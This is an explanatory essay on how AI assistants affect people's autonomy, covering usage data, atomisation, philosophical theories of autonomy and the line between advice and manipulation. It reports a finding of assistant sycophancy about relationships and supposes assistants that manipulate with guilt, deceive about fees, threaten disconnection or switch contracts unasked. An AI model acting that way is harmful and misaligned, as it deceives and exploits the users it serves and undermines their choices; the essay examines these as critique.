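# How AI assistants affect the personal autonomy and choices of workers and consumers

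## AI assistants in everyday choices, and what atomisation means

An AI assistant is a conversational AI system that answers questions, gives advice or acts for a user across many kinds of task. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People ask them which car to buy, whether to leave a job and how to word a complaint to a landlord. Many use them at work, where employers may also use software to assign tasks and monitor how staff do them.

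A person has autonomy when they govern their life by their own values and reasons. An assistant can support this by supplying information or advice that the person could not otherwise get. It can also interfere with it, because most assistants belong to companies with commercial interests. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), for instance, writes in *The Work Now Within Reach* that the company supports free access to ChatGPT with advertising. A large part of the public now has private, one-on-one conversations with assistants from a handful of such companies. Social theorists have long worried about people facing large organisations individually, a condition they call atomisation.

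### From answering to advising to acting

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) set out to give the first systematic treatment of the ethical questions that assistants raise. Most of them worked at Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. They define an assistant as "an artificial agent with a natural language interface" whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions on the user's behalf, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations.

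Under that definition, a system is an assistant because of what its developers intend it to do, much as a sales assistant holds that job because they are supposed to recommend products, whether or not they do it well. An assistant that sends an email its user never wanted is therefore still an assistant, though a malfunctioning one. The definition also includes no moral test. A system can qualify without making anyone's choices better or freer, so calling a product an assistant does not show whether it supports autonomy.

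Meeting a user's expectations takes more than following instructions. Gabriel and colleagues want an assistant to avoid steps that would surprise the user, and to check with the user before taking any such step. In their example, an assistant booking a restaurant asks about cuisine, place and time, checks the user's calendar for clashes, searches the web, offers the user some options, then fills in and submits the restaurant's form.

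The user hands over a little more at each stage of that booking. If the assistant only answers a question about which restaurants are open, the user still does the choosing. Once it advises, the user can refuse the advice but is now looking at a shortlist that something else drew up. When it acts, the user may see only the confirmation. An assistant that takes actions itself, such as buying, booking or negotiating, is an AI agent. (For Gabriel and colleagues every assistant is an agent, but in ordinary use the word "assistant" also covers systems that only talk.)

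In 2024, language models were reported to have only some ability to plan and to often need human hints. Companies now sell AI agents as ordinary products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, which connects to a user's other applications.

OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages by what the user wants. Its *Signals individual data* defines "asking" as seeking information, "doing" as requesting an output or a task, and "expressing" as sharing a view or feeling without wanting anything back. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside work, where asking remains the largest category. Doing includes requests to draft a letter, so these figures do not measure how often people let an agent spend money or commit them to something.

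### How many people use assistants, and for what

OpenAI announced on 31 July 2026 that it had passed one billion active users. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) notes that the count includes ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the programming tool Codex. By September, Friar put the figure at more than one billion a week. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reports a similar number for that app, and Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) gives 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. These are the companies' own totals. They cover different periods and count some of the same people more than once, so adding them would not show how many people use these products.

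*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026. The chart in Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* shows that 24% used chatbots daily and 51% did not use them. About four in ten adults used chatbots to look for information, and 38% of those with jobs used them for tasks at work. A quarter or fewer of adults used them for medical advice, and one in ten for emotional support. Six in ten read AI summaries in search results, which is more than the share who used chatbots, so some people read AI-written answers without having decided to consult an assistant.

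A year earlier, 26% of US adults had already used AI for shopping at some point, and 16% had used it for companionship, according to AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025).

Use of AI assistants is rising quickly, although polls disagree about the level. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*, reports that the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Pew had found 24% using chatbots daily in February, before that rise began. Differences in wording or sampling probably explain the gap, and a trend within one series of polls is more reliable than any single level. Use is also growing outside the United States. Across six countries, weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% to 34% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025).

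Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is the most detailed source on personal decisions. The company drew a random sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used an automatic classifier to find those in which someone asked what they themselves should do. Roughly 38,000 qualified, or 6% of the filtered set. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

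The 6% figure excludes much of the influence on decisions because Anthropic left out requests for objective information. Someone who asks how two mortgages differ and signs for one the next day would not be counted. Claude's users are also not representative of the public. Still, the conversations included questions about immigration, infant care, medication doses and credit card debt, and some people told Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. For them, the assistant may have added an option where there was none. In 22% of cases, people mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends, professionals or websites. The true share is presumably higher, since people do not have to mention their other sources.

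### How developers make an assistant

Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting it until it predicts the next word well. In an example from Gabriel and colleagues, the model predicts whether "door" or "chair" is more likely to follow "Someone opened the". At this stage the model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers then train it on examples of good conversations and with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate sample replies, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict the ratings, and they then adjust the first model towards replies that score well. Another AI system can do the rating instead. When Anthropic wanted Claude to be less flattering about people's relationships, it wrote artificial scenarios based on the ways users push back, had Claude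 produce two replies to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles. Both approaches favour replies that the grader approves of, which may not serve the person who asked.

The operator, the company that runs the assistant, may have built the model or may rent it from another firm. It then adds its own instructions in a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's messages and that the user does not normally see. A system prompt can set a tone, rule out certain topics or tell the assistant to recommend the operator's own products, and the operator can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. Many assistants also have a memory, software that saves details from past conversations and supplies them to the model in later ones. Gabriel and colleagues imagined an assistant that would keep a sleep-deprived user's mornings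 free of meetings. Friar expects the line between business and private use to blur as OpenAI's products learn about people in both settings. Some services let users read and delete what the memory holds, but few users can inspect the system prompt, and none can tell from a single reply which parts came from training, the operator or their own stored history.

### Atomisation in Tocqueville, Durkheim and Arendt

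The French magistrate Alexis de Tocqueville travelled through the United States in 1831 and 1832. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he described "individualism" as a calm and considered feeling that leads each citizen to withdraw into a circle of family and friends and leave the wider society to itself. He argued that aristocracy had tied everyone to people above and below them, however unjustly, and that democracy cut those ties, leaving citizens independent but weak on their own. He thought Americans had found a remedy in voluntary associations and in newspapers, which helped scattered people who wanted the same thing find one another. Where such habits failed, he feared that a mild and protective government would meet people's needs and leave them less and less occasion to use their own will.

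Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, tried to measure the strength of social ties by their effects. In *Suicide* (1897) he compared suicide rates between groups. He attributed the higher rates among Protestants than Catholics, and among unmarried than married people, to weaker integration into a community. Later researchers have challenged the religious comparison. His proposal for the economy, in his 1902 preface to the second edition of *The Division of Labour in Society*, is more directly relevant to workers. He argued that occupational groups should stand between individuals and an overgrown state, so that unorganised individuals would not face it alone.

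In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), the political theorist Hannah Arendt argued that totalitarian movements drew on "atomised" masses, people whose ties through class and party had broken down. A chapter she added to later editions separates isolation from loneliness. Isolated people cannot act because nobody will act with them, while lonely people feel deserted by all human company. Arendt was writing about terror, which is far removed from consumer software, but her distinction is useful here. A courier with a happy family and plenty of friends may still be isolated, in her sense, when the delivery company changes the pay.

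For users of AI assistants, atomisation means that each person deals with a large organisation alone and has weak ties to others in the same position. It concerns what people can learn from one another and do together, so someone can be atomised without feeling lonely.

Atomisation applies to assistants because each user sees only their own conversations, while the operator can study millions. In the guidance study, Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic (agreeing with people or praising them too readily) more often in conversations about relationships than in guidance conversations generally. No user could have found that out from their own chats. Someone told by an assistant that their partner is in the wrong cannot know how many others heard the same that day on equally one-sided evidence. Workers face the same problem when a company's software deals with each of them separately and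 they have no common place to compare what it told them.

Users of an AI assistant find it harder to compare how they are treated than supermarket shoppers do. Customers have always dealt individually with large firms, and a supermarket knows far more about its shoppers than they know about each other. But its shelf prices are the same for everyone, so two strangers can easily compare what they are charged. An assistant composes each reply for one person, partly from that person's history, so a difference between two replies might reflect different needs, the operator's interests or chance. Users would have to pool many conversations to tell which.

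There is also evidence that assistants may not isolate their users. Companies publish some of what they see, and OpenAI lets anyone download its aggregate usage data, although it decides what to measure and release. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that assistants might find common ground between people that was previously out of reach. Using an assistant alone does not necessarily isolate a person, so whether it does should be investigated case by case.

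### Steering, dependence and the means to compare

Criticism of AI assistants often conflates whether they steer people, whether people come to depend on them, and whether people lose the means to compare experiences and act with others. One can be true without the others, so each needs its own test.

Steering is any shift in a person's choices towards an outcome that someone else has set. It need not be deceptive or harmful, as when a health service's assistant nudges patients towards a vaccination. Researchers can detect steering by giving similar people assistants that differ only in their instructions and comparing what they choose. Asking people afterwards whether they felt pressured gives much weaker evidence, since they may not notice an influence that worked.

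To test for dependence, researchers have to take the assistant away and compare what people can still do with their own earlier performance or with that of people who never had one. Heavy use alone is weak evidence of dependence. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. This could equally reflect growing reliance or people finding more uses for a good tool.

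Neither of these tests would detect a loss of comparison between people, because both look at individuals. Suppose ten thousand tenants of one landlord each ask an assistant about the same unlawful fee. Each might get accurate advice, free of anyone else's agenda, and each might have coped without it. They could still all pay the fee or dispute it separately, without learning that the other tenants were charged it too and that they had grounds for a joint complaint. To detect this, an investigator has to examine whether members of the group can find out what others in their position were told or offered, and whether they have any way to act on it together.

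## Deciding what makes a choice a person's own

An experiment can show that an assistant changed what people chose. Deciding whether the choice was still their own requires a standard of autonomy, and the standards philosophers have proposed conflict even in ordinary cases.

Suppose Helen's broadband contract is about to end. She asks an AI assistant to pick a new one, answers a few questions about how she uses the internet, and signs the two-year contract it recommends. Months later the connection works and she is content. Her contentment is little evidence by itself that the choice was her own, since a skilful deception would have left her just as content. Whether it was her own depends on other facts, such as which offers the assistant left out and who pays the company that runs it.

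The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) groups the usual conditions of autonomy under competence and authenticity. Competence includes the ability to reason and to control oneself. Authenticity means that a person's desires and values are in some sense their own. The entry also separates autonomy over a whole life from autonomy in one matter. Smokers who cannot quit, for example, may govern the rest of their lives well. Helen is a competent adult, and one bad contract would not change that, so her case is mainly about authenticity and the power others have over her choice.

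### Endorsing a desire, and how the desire arose

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to act on that want, which he called a "second-order volition". An unwilling addict and a willing addict both crave a drug and take it, but the unwilling addict wishes not to act on the craving, while the willing addict is glad to. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers took up his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. On that model, people act autonomously when they want to act on the desire that moves them.

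Helen passes easily because she wants the contract and is happy to be someone who leaves such things to an assistant. She would fail if, say, the assistant's warnings about an expiring offer had made her sign in a panic she was trying to resist.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire. If a higher desire makes Helen's wish for the contract her own, that higher desire seems to need endorsing too, and so on without end. Frankfurt had said that a "decisive commitment" could stop the series, but Watson called this answer arbitrary. Frankfurt later conceded that the notion had been "terribly obscure", as Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, his revised answer was that a commitment is decisive when the person makes it without reservation and sees no reason to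 deliberate further. That is a reasonable place to stop deliberating, but it helps little with assistants, because people also have no reservations about an influence they have not noticed.

The same encyclopedia describes a hypnotist who tampers with a person's second-order desires. The hypnotised person endorses what they do, yet few of us would call them autonomous. An assistant might do something similar by persuading Helen, over many conversations, that comparing prices is a waste of her time.

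Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, dealt with such cases by adding a condition. People must identify with what motivates them, and they must come to do so in a way that meets certain procedural constraints. He called this second requirement procedural independence, and it rules out hypnosis and deception. If the assistant misled Helen about the cancellation fee, her choice would fail the test however pleased she was.

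Deciding which influences disqualify a choice as a person's own is difficult. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists manipulation, coercion, psychological disturbance and unacceptable social conditioning, but leaves the theory's defenders to define them. A friend's enthusiasm and an assistant's warm tone both influence what Helen wants, and someone has to decide whether either is disqualifying. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that a person can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still lack autonomy. The standard example is the willing slave. Dworkin accepted that someone could autonomously decide to live at another's command, which his critics take as proof that his account is missing something. His defenders reply that an account that excluded such people would reserve autonomy for ways of life the theorist approves of.

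John Christman proposed in 1991 that autonomy depends on how a desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. The first is that the person did not resist the desire's development when paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. The second is that the lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. The third is that the person's reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

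Suppose Helen first wanted a cheap rolling contract but came to want a two-year television package during the conversation. To apply Christman's test, someone would show her how that happened, including the cheaper deals that the assistant had passed over. The desire would still be hers if she didn't mind, but not if she objected, even though the contract and her months of satisfaction with it would be the same in both cases. The test could therefore give opposite results for two customers who had identical conversations.

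In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, a reply to Mele, Christman (1993) admitted that hypothetical tests are troublesome because irrelevant accidents can affect what someone would have done. For example, Helen might object only because the disclosure used alarming words. He also saw that someone can love playing the piano and hate how their teacher taught it. Likewise, Helen might resent how the assistant led her to the package and still, on reflection, want it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of someone who freely gives up their autonomy. Nothing is wrong with how the desire arose, but the person no longer governs their own life.

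Christman has since argued that a desire can be a person's own even if they don't identify with it, as long as they don't feel alienated from it. Quante criticises this change in *Autonomous by Default* (2013). For everyday purchases, the change seems an improvement, because hardly anybody identifies with their desire for something like a broadband package.

### Options, relationships and unchecked power

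Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, also thought autonomy depends partly on things outside the person's mind. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he held that autonomous people have the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, use them to choose how to live, have adequate options, and are free from coercion and manipulation. He imagined a man trapped for life in a pit with enough to eat, who can decide only things like whether to sleep now or a little later. Nobody manipulates this man, and he may endorse every decision he makes, but he lacks adequate options.

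Helen would fail Raz's test if the assistant showed her one contract and she had no practical way of finding the others. She would also fail if only one provider served her street, but that would not be the assistant's fault. One objection is that the test also fails people who willingly accept narrow lives. A nun in an enclosed order, for example, has few options but may have thought harder about her life than most people do. Raz can answer that she had adequate options when she entered, but he then needs to say how wide the range of options must be and how long it must stay open.

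Feminist philosophers have questioned the idea that an autonomous person decides alone. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, collects several of these philosophers' accounts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relational theorists generally examine how social ties strengthen or obstruct a person's ability to pursue their goals. Some philosophers add that people must regard themselves as worthy of making the decision. If a partner has told Helen for years that she is hopeless with money, and she asks the assistant because she believes it, her choice may fall short of autonomy even if the assistant does nothing wrong. An assistant that explained the tariffs to her might leave her better able to decide the next time.

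Marilyn Friedman's example of a hermit counts against the more demanding relational accounts. A person shaped by family and society could still autonomously choose to live alone, so autonomy does not seem to require continuing relationships. Other critics worry that describing oppressed people as less autonomous underrates the abilities they have.

Philosophers often use Philip Pettit's theory of freedom to explain what independence from others involves. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that people are unfree when someone has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master may do as they please, but only as long as the master allows it. On this view, anyone who has such power over others makes them unfree, even if they mean well.

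On this view, Helen could have a complaint even if her contract were the best on the market. She would depend on the operator's goodwill if she could neither detect nor contest a change to the assistant's system prompt and could not easily move to another assistant. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who understand freedom as the absence of interference, reply to Pettit that an unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. Helen's ability to turn down a recommendation also matters, because the operator's power over her would be much closer to a master's if she had authorised the assistant to sign contracts itself.

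A choice as minor as a broadband contract may still matter to a person's autonomy when it is one of many. John Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, uses the idea of "micro-domination", taken from Tom O'Shea's work on disability, to explain how small decisions can add up. People who rely on carers may need someone's cooperation to get up, eat and go out. Each decision that others impose on them is too small to take to court, but together these decisions shape how they live. Danaher sees a similar pattern when software helps to decide which route people drive, what news they read and whom they talk to. He gives the example of Janet Vertesi, a researcher who tried to hide her pregnancy from online marketers by avoiding card payments and social media, and whose behaviour was then flagged as potentially criminal. Her experience shows that opting out of commercial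 tracking can have bad consequences, but one case does not show how common the problem is.

The accounts disagree most clearly about commissions. Suppose the provider pays the assistant's operator for each new customer, Helen does not know this, and the payment did not affect the recommendation.

| Account | What would make the choice not Helen's own | Is the undisclosed commission enough? |
|---|---|---|
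| Frankfurt (endorsement) | She signed on an impulse that she did not want to act on | No |
| Dworkin (procedural independence) | Deception or manipulation produced her approval | Only if silence about it counts as deception |
| Christman (history) | She would have resisted had she seen how her preference formed | Only if knowing about it would have made her resist |
| Raz (options and independence) | She lacked adequate alternatives, or someone coerced or manipulated her | Only if silence about it counts as manipulation |
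| Relational accounts | Her circumstances had undermined her ability or confidence to decide | No |
| Pettit (non-domination) | The operator could change the advice at will and answer to nobody | Unchecked power is enough, with or without a commission |

### Philosophers on AI assistants

Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), considered three common objections to using assistants and found none decisive. He was writing about Siri, recommendation software and messaging apps, several years before ChatGPT, but the objections have hardly changed.

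The writer Nicholas Carr argued that people who hand mental work to machines lose the ability to do it. Danaher accepts that this probably happens but denies that it is always a loss. When his bank began to categorise his spending automatically, he stopped keeping track of it in his head and saved more money each month. He argues that losing an ability matters if the task is valuable in itself, if the damage spreads to other abilities, or if the person is likely to lose access to the tool. Few people would miss being able to compare tariffs. But the banking example favours his argument because he could see his savings grow. Helen cannot see the contracts that the assistant did not mention, so she needs some knowledge of the market to notice a poor recommendation.

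Danaher applies Raz's conditions for autonomy to AI assistants. He argues that someone who does not understand how an assistant reached its recommendation can still understand their own reasons for deferring to it, and that an assistant may make a person's options more usable by filtering a long list. Independence worries him most, because companies build assistants for profit and can keep adjusting what each user sees. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term "hypernudging" for this constant, personalised adjustment. In 2018 Danaher thought it differed from ordinary nudging only in degree. He noted that nobody's preferences are entirely of their own making, that the Church once had far more control over Europeans' choices, and that it is easier to find someone to hold responsible when a few well-known firms control a technology.

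In his 2019 chapter, Danaher is less reassuring than he was a year earlier. He concludes that "it may genuinely be different this time", because software can adapt faster than people can notice and resist. He also discusses Yuval Noah Harari's worry that personalisation weakens solidarity, which would add to atomisation. Danaher presents this as a plausible mechanism but gives no evidence of how often it operates.

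The remaining objection, from the philosopher Evan Selinger, is about personal relationships. An affectionate message has value partly because the sender was thinking of you when they wrote it, and this is lost when an app sends one on a schedule. Danaher agrees about such messages but thinks the objection does not apply to tasks that people value for their results. Helen's sister might mind if the assistant wrote her birthday message, but nobody minds whether Helen was personally involved in choosing her broadband.

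Carina Prunkl, in *Human Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), separates authenticity (whether people's beliefs and values are their own) from agency (whether they have meaningful options and can act on them). An assistant can affect one without the other. It might give Helen more good contracts to choose from while gradually changing what she looks for in a contract. A single score for autonomy would hide this difference.

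So far Helen has acted first. Suppose instead that the assistant notices that her contract is ending, predicts what she would like, switches her and tells her afterwards. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, in *The Intercepted Self* (2025), describe such systems as intercepting a person's initiative. They warn that an assistant that works best when its user is predictable might hold people to their past preferences and make it harder for them to discover new ones. An assistant that aims to keep people engaged might learn to exploit changes in their preferences. They also doubt that people can fully own a plan that a system predicted and carried out for them, and question whether those people would take responsibility if it went badly. Their argument is conceptual, and they present these effects as possibilities for research to examine.

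The standards conflict when the assistant correctly predicts what Helen wants. She will endorse the result and may not object to how it came about, but Raz requires people to use their abilities to choose, and she did not use hers. Her approval afterwards is also weak evidence because, as Schiller and colleagues point out, behaviour can form preferences as well as express them. People often come to like what they already have. A standing instruction would largely solve these problems. If Helen had told the assistant to switch her every year to the cheapest contract above a certain speed, the switch would carry out a decision she had made.

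In *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025) consider what it would take for users to keep control of assistants that act for them. They borrow a standard from debates about autonomous weapons. Under this standard, a system should respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved, and its actions should be traceable to a person who understands the system and can take responsibility. They find the standard hard to apply to a personal assistant because nobody has defined what its job includes. They also identify a trade-off. An assistant that follows a user's exact preferences may keep renewing a package that no longer suits them, while one that follows what the user would ideally want may do things they cannot understand.

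### The case for handing the choice over

People have always delegated decisions, and few people would say that hiring an accountant makes someone less autonomous. In medicine, where respect for autonomy is a professional obligation, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress hold that autonomous choice is "a right, not a duty of patients". A patient may, for instance, decide to follow a religious tradition without working everything out for herself. Helen has limited attention and may reasonably prefer to spend it on her work or her children. If she decides that comparing broadband tariffs isn't worth an evening, that decision reflects her priorities better than a dutiful comparison would.

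Helen's choice would not be free and well informed without the assistant either. She would face introductory prices that later rise, advertisements, sales calls and perhaps an automatic renewal, and she might well choose by brand name. Danaher cites a warning from Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom against status quo bias, which here would mean counting the risks of a new technology while ignoring those of existing arrangements. A fair comparison is between the choice Helen makes with the assistant and the one she would have made without it, under all the existing pressures. An assistant could free her from some of these pressures, for example by telling her that her present provider charges loyal customers more.

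Help with choosing may matter most to people who are short of money or time. Danaher draws on research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, who argue that scarcity absorbs attention and leaves people less able to deal with other problems. An assistant could handle some of those problems for them. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because attempts to repeat parts of the scarcity research have had mixed results, as have studies of whether too many options leave people unable to choose. But the argument holds without either finding, because some people lack the time to compare contracts properly.

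People can also use a tool to hold themselves to their own decisions. Danaher used software that blocked distracting apps while he wrote his chapter. Helen could tell her assistant never to offer her the sports channels she always regrets buying, which would remove options but leave her more in control.

These arguments show that an unaided choice is not always more autonomous than an assisted one. They establish less about any particular assistant, because they depend on Helen knowing roughly what she has handed over and being able to take it back. Danaher accepts that completely automatic deference would be a serious problem. The comparison with an accountant is also incomplete, because accountants usually owe their clients professional duties and can lose their licence for breaking them. Danaher confines his defence to people who decide to delegate in their personal lives, where he says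 nobody is legally or morally compelled to use an assistant, so it does not cover employees whose company chose the assistant for them.

### Checking an assistant against each standard

Someone who adopts Frankfurt's standard can ask users, in interviews or a survey, whether they approve of the desires they act on. This is cheap, and most customers who are satisfied will meet the standard. The method would catch compulsive use that people regret, but it would miss any influence that had also shaped users' approval.

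To apply Dworkin's standard, an evaluator has to examine the assistant's methods as well as its users' opinions. The evaluator needs to define manipulation, then read conversations and, where the operator permits it, the system prompt. To apply Christman's standard, researchers could show people how the assistant arrived at its recommendation, including any payments and omitted offers, and count how many change their minds. They would need to try several wordings because of the problem of accidental influences, and to ask about the product separately from the process because of the piano teacher example.

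Raz's condition on options is the easiest to check from outside. An evaluator can collect the contracts available at Helen's address on the same day and compare them with those the assistant showed her. A relational standard requires knowing more about the users, such as whether they have anyone else to ask and whether they feel entitled to question the advice. An assistant might do well with confident customers and badly with others, so an average across all users could mislead.

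An evaluator can begin applying Pettit's standard before anyone has bought anything by examining the rules that govern the assistant: who can change its instructions, whether users find out, whether they can challenge a recommendation, and how easily they can take their data elsewhere. These checks don't measure the quality of the assistant's advice.

For a single purchase, the most useful approach is probably to combine Christman's test with a comparison of the available options. This allows for differences in what people want and can detect an influence that the user has missed. For an assistant that many people rely on every day, Pettit's standard also accounts for the risk that good advice may later change, which no study of individual choices can do.

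A demanding standard can also leave people less protected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that autonomy protects adults from others who would overrule them for their own good. If every purchase that involved a biased adviser counted as non-autonomous, almost anyone's decisions would be open to correction. The encyclopedia therefore distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal that few or no people attain. Helen's basic autonomy is reason enough to let her keep a contract she wants, however she came by it. The stricter standards are better suited to judging the assistant. If it fails them, the remedy is to change how it works or to let Helen out of the contract, and she should still make the next choice herself.

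## Telling manipulation from advice and persuasion

Dworkin and Raz both held that manipulation can stop a choice from being a person's own. To apply their standards to Helen's broadband contract, an evaluator needs to know what counts as manipulation. Roughly, it is influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning rather than giving them reasons. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition.

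### Five ways to influence a choice

Suppose the assistant's operator earns most when customers take a two-year contract with television. The assistant could move Helen towards that contract in at least five ways.

| Form of influence | What the assistant might tell Helen | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | "You watch films most evenings, and this contract includes them for £5 a month less than you pay now." | Gives her relevant facts that she can check |
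| Nudging | "I've put the two-year contract first and selected it for you. The other five are below." | Changes how the options appear but leaves them all open |
| Manipulation | "You feel guilty about working late. Don't let the children down on this as well." | Uses guilt that has little to do with broadband |
| Deception | "You can cancel at any time without a fee", when there is a fee | Gives her a false belief |
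| Coercion | "Accept the two-year contract, or I'll disconnect your present service tonight." | Leaves her no acceptable alternative |

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats deception as a special case of manipulation. Manipulation does not require a false statement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real crashes. Similarly, the assistant could truthfully tell Helen that the cheapest provider had an outage last month without mentioning that the others did too.

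Coercion leaves a person's reasoning intact. If the assistant threatened to cut Helen off, she might reason well and sign because every alternative was worse. An assistant that only talks has few ways to coerce her, but an AI agent that controls her account could carry out the threat.

Real conversations mix advice, persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames a client about their body. An evaluator should therefore classify each part of a conversation before judging the whole.

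### What makes an influence manipulative

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. An assistant that quietly leaves out the cheaper contracts fits this definition.

But manipulation can also be open. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She cancels the trip out of guilt, though she may know exactly what he is doing. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, describes a marketing expert who sees more and more adverts for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. An assistant could likewise tell Helen that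 it earns £80 if she signs and that it is about to make her feel guilty, and she might still sign out of guilt.

Carroll and colleagues defend a version of the hidden-influence view. They argue that people who know about an influence and accept it are being persuaded, while those who know about it and don't accept it are being coerced. This doesn't fit Helen, who might give in to guilt that she resents, but she isn't being coerced because five other contracts are still open to her.

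The choice of definition also affects the remedy. If manipulation has to be hidden, disclosure ends it. Klenk objects that this makes victims responsible for spotting it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and tests whether an interface that exposes the tactics can counter their effect on beliefs. Such an interface may help many people, but the marketing expert already knew everything it could have shown her.

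Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that a belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. Noggle's definition covers the openly announced guilt trip, because guilt about working late is a poor basis for choosing television channels. It also allows appeals to emotions that suit the situation. A frightening warning would help Helen see the danger accurately if the cheapest contract would disconnect her mother's medical alarm.

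Noggle's definition fits pressure less well. Suppose the assistant ends every answer for two weeks, even answers about recipes, with a reminder about the contract, and Helen signs to make it stop. She believes nothing false, and her irritation is justified. In 2025 Noggle extended his account to cover such cases, arguing that pressure leads people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. But Helen may have reasonably decided that stopping the reminders was worth £3 a month, in which case she did not act against her better judgement.

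Klenk looks at how the influencer chose the method. On his account, people manipulate someone if they use a method to get that person to do, think or feel something without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person has to do so. He first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he explains that he now prefers "indifference" because manipulators often plan with great care. His definition covers the guilt trip, the baby adverts and the nagging.

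Klenk's definition may cover too much. Klenk accepts that it includes a great deal of selling and much of what parents do with small children, and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. A more awkward case for the definition is an operator that tests many scripts, finds that a complete and accurate comparison sells the most contracts, and uses it only for that reason. By this definition the operator is manipulating Helen, although she reads exactly what an honest adviser would have written. She has grounds to distrust an operator that would drop the honest script as soon as another sold better, but nothing has impaired her reasoning.

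Noggle's definition is probably the most practical for judging a conversation, because an evaluator can check whether a claim is true and whether a fear is proportionate. The evaluator has to check for pressure separately. Klenk's definition is more useful for judging how the operator designed the assistant. Some philosophers doubt that any definition will fit every case, and Barnhill has argued that it is often more important to identify exactly what people object to in an influence and ask whether that is a problem.

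### Nudges, hypernudges and conversation

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea of a nudge in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge influences people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any or changing prices much. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, patients may be more likely to agree to an operation if the surgeon says that 90% of patients survive it than if the surgeon says that 10% die.

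An assistant has to list one contract first, but that does not justify sorting Helen's contracts by commission. Defenders of nudges point out that some presentation is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the case of a man on a crowded train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse his. Thaler and Sunstein meant nudges to help people make better choices, while sorting by commission uses the same technique to benefit the operator.

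Whether a nudge is manipulative seems to depend on how it works, though philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms are manipulative. For example, sorting the contracts by total cost over two years would help Helen compare them, while selecting one in advance would rely on her not bothering to change it.

A hypernudge, as Yeung described it in 2017, is a choice environment that software continuously updates using data about the person. An ordinary nudge, such as fruit at eye level in a cafeteria, is the same for everyone and doesn't change in response to each person. The software behind a hypernudge records how someone responds to what they see and adjusts the display again. It also uses results from many other users to identify which changes work. If Helen lingers over discounts late in the evening, a comparison website could show her more of them at that hour, and keep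 doing so if similar customers then buy more.

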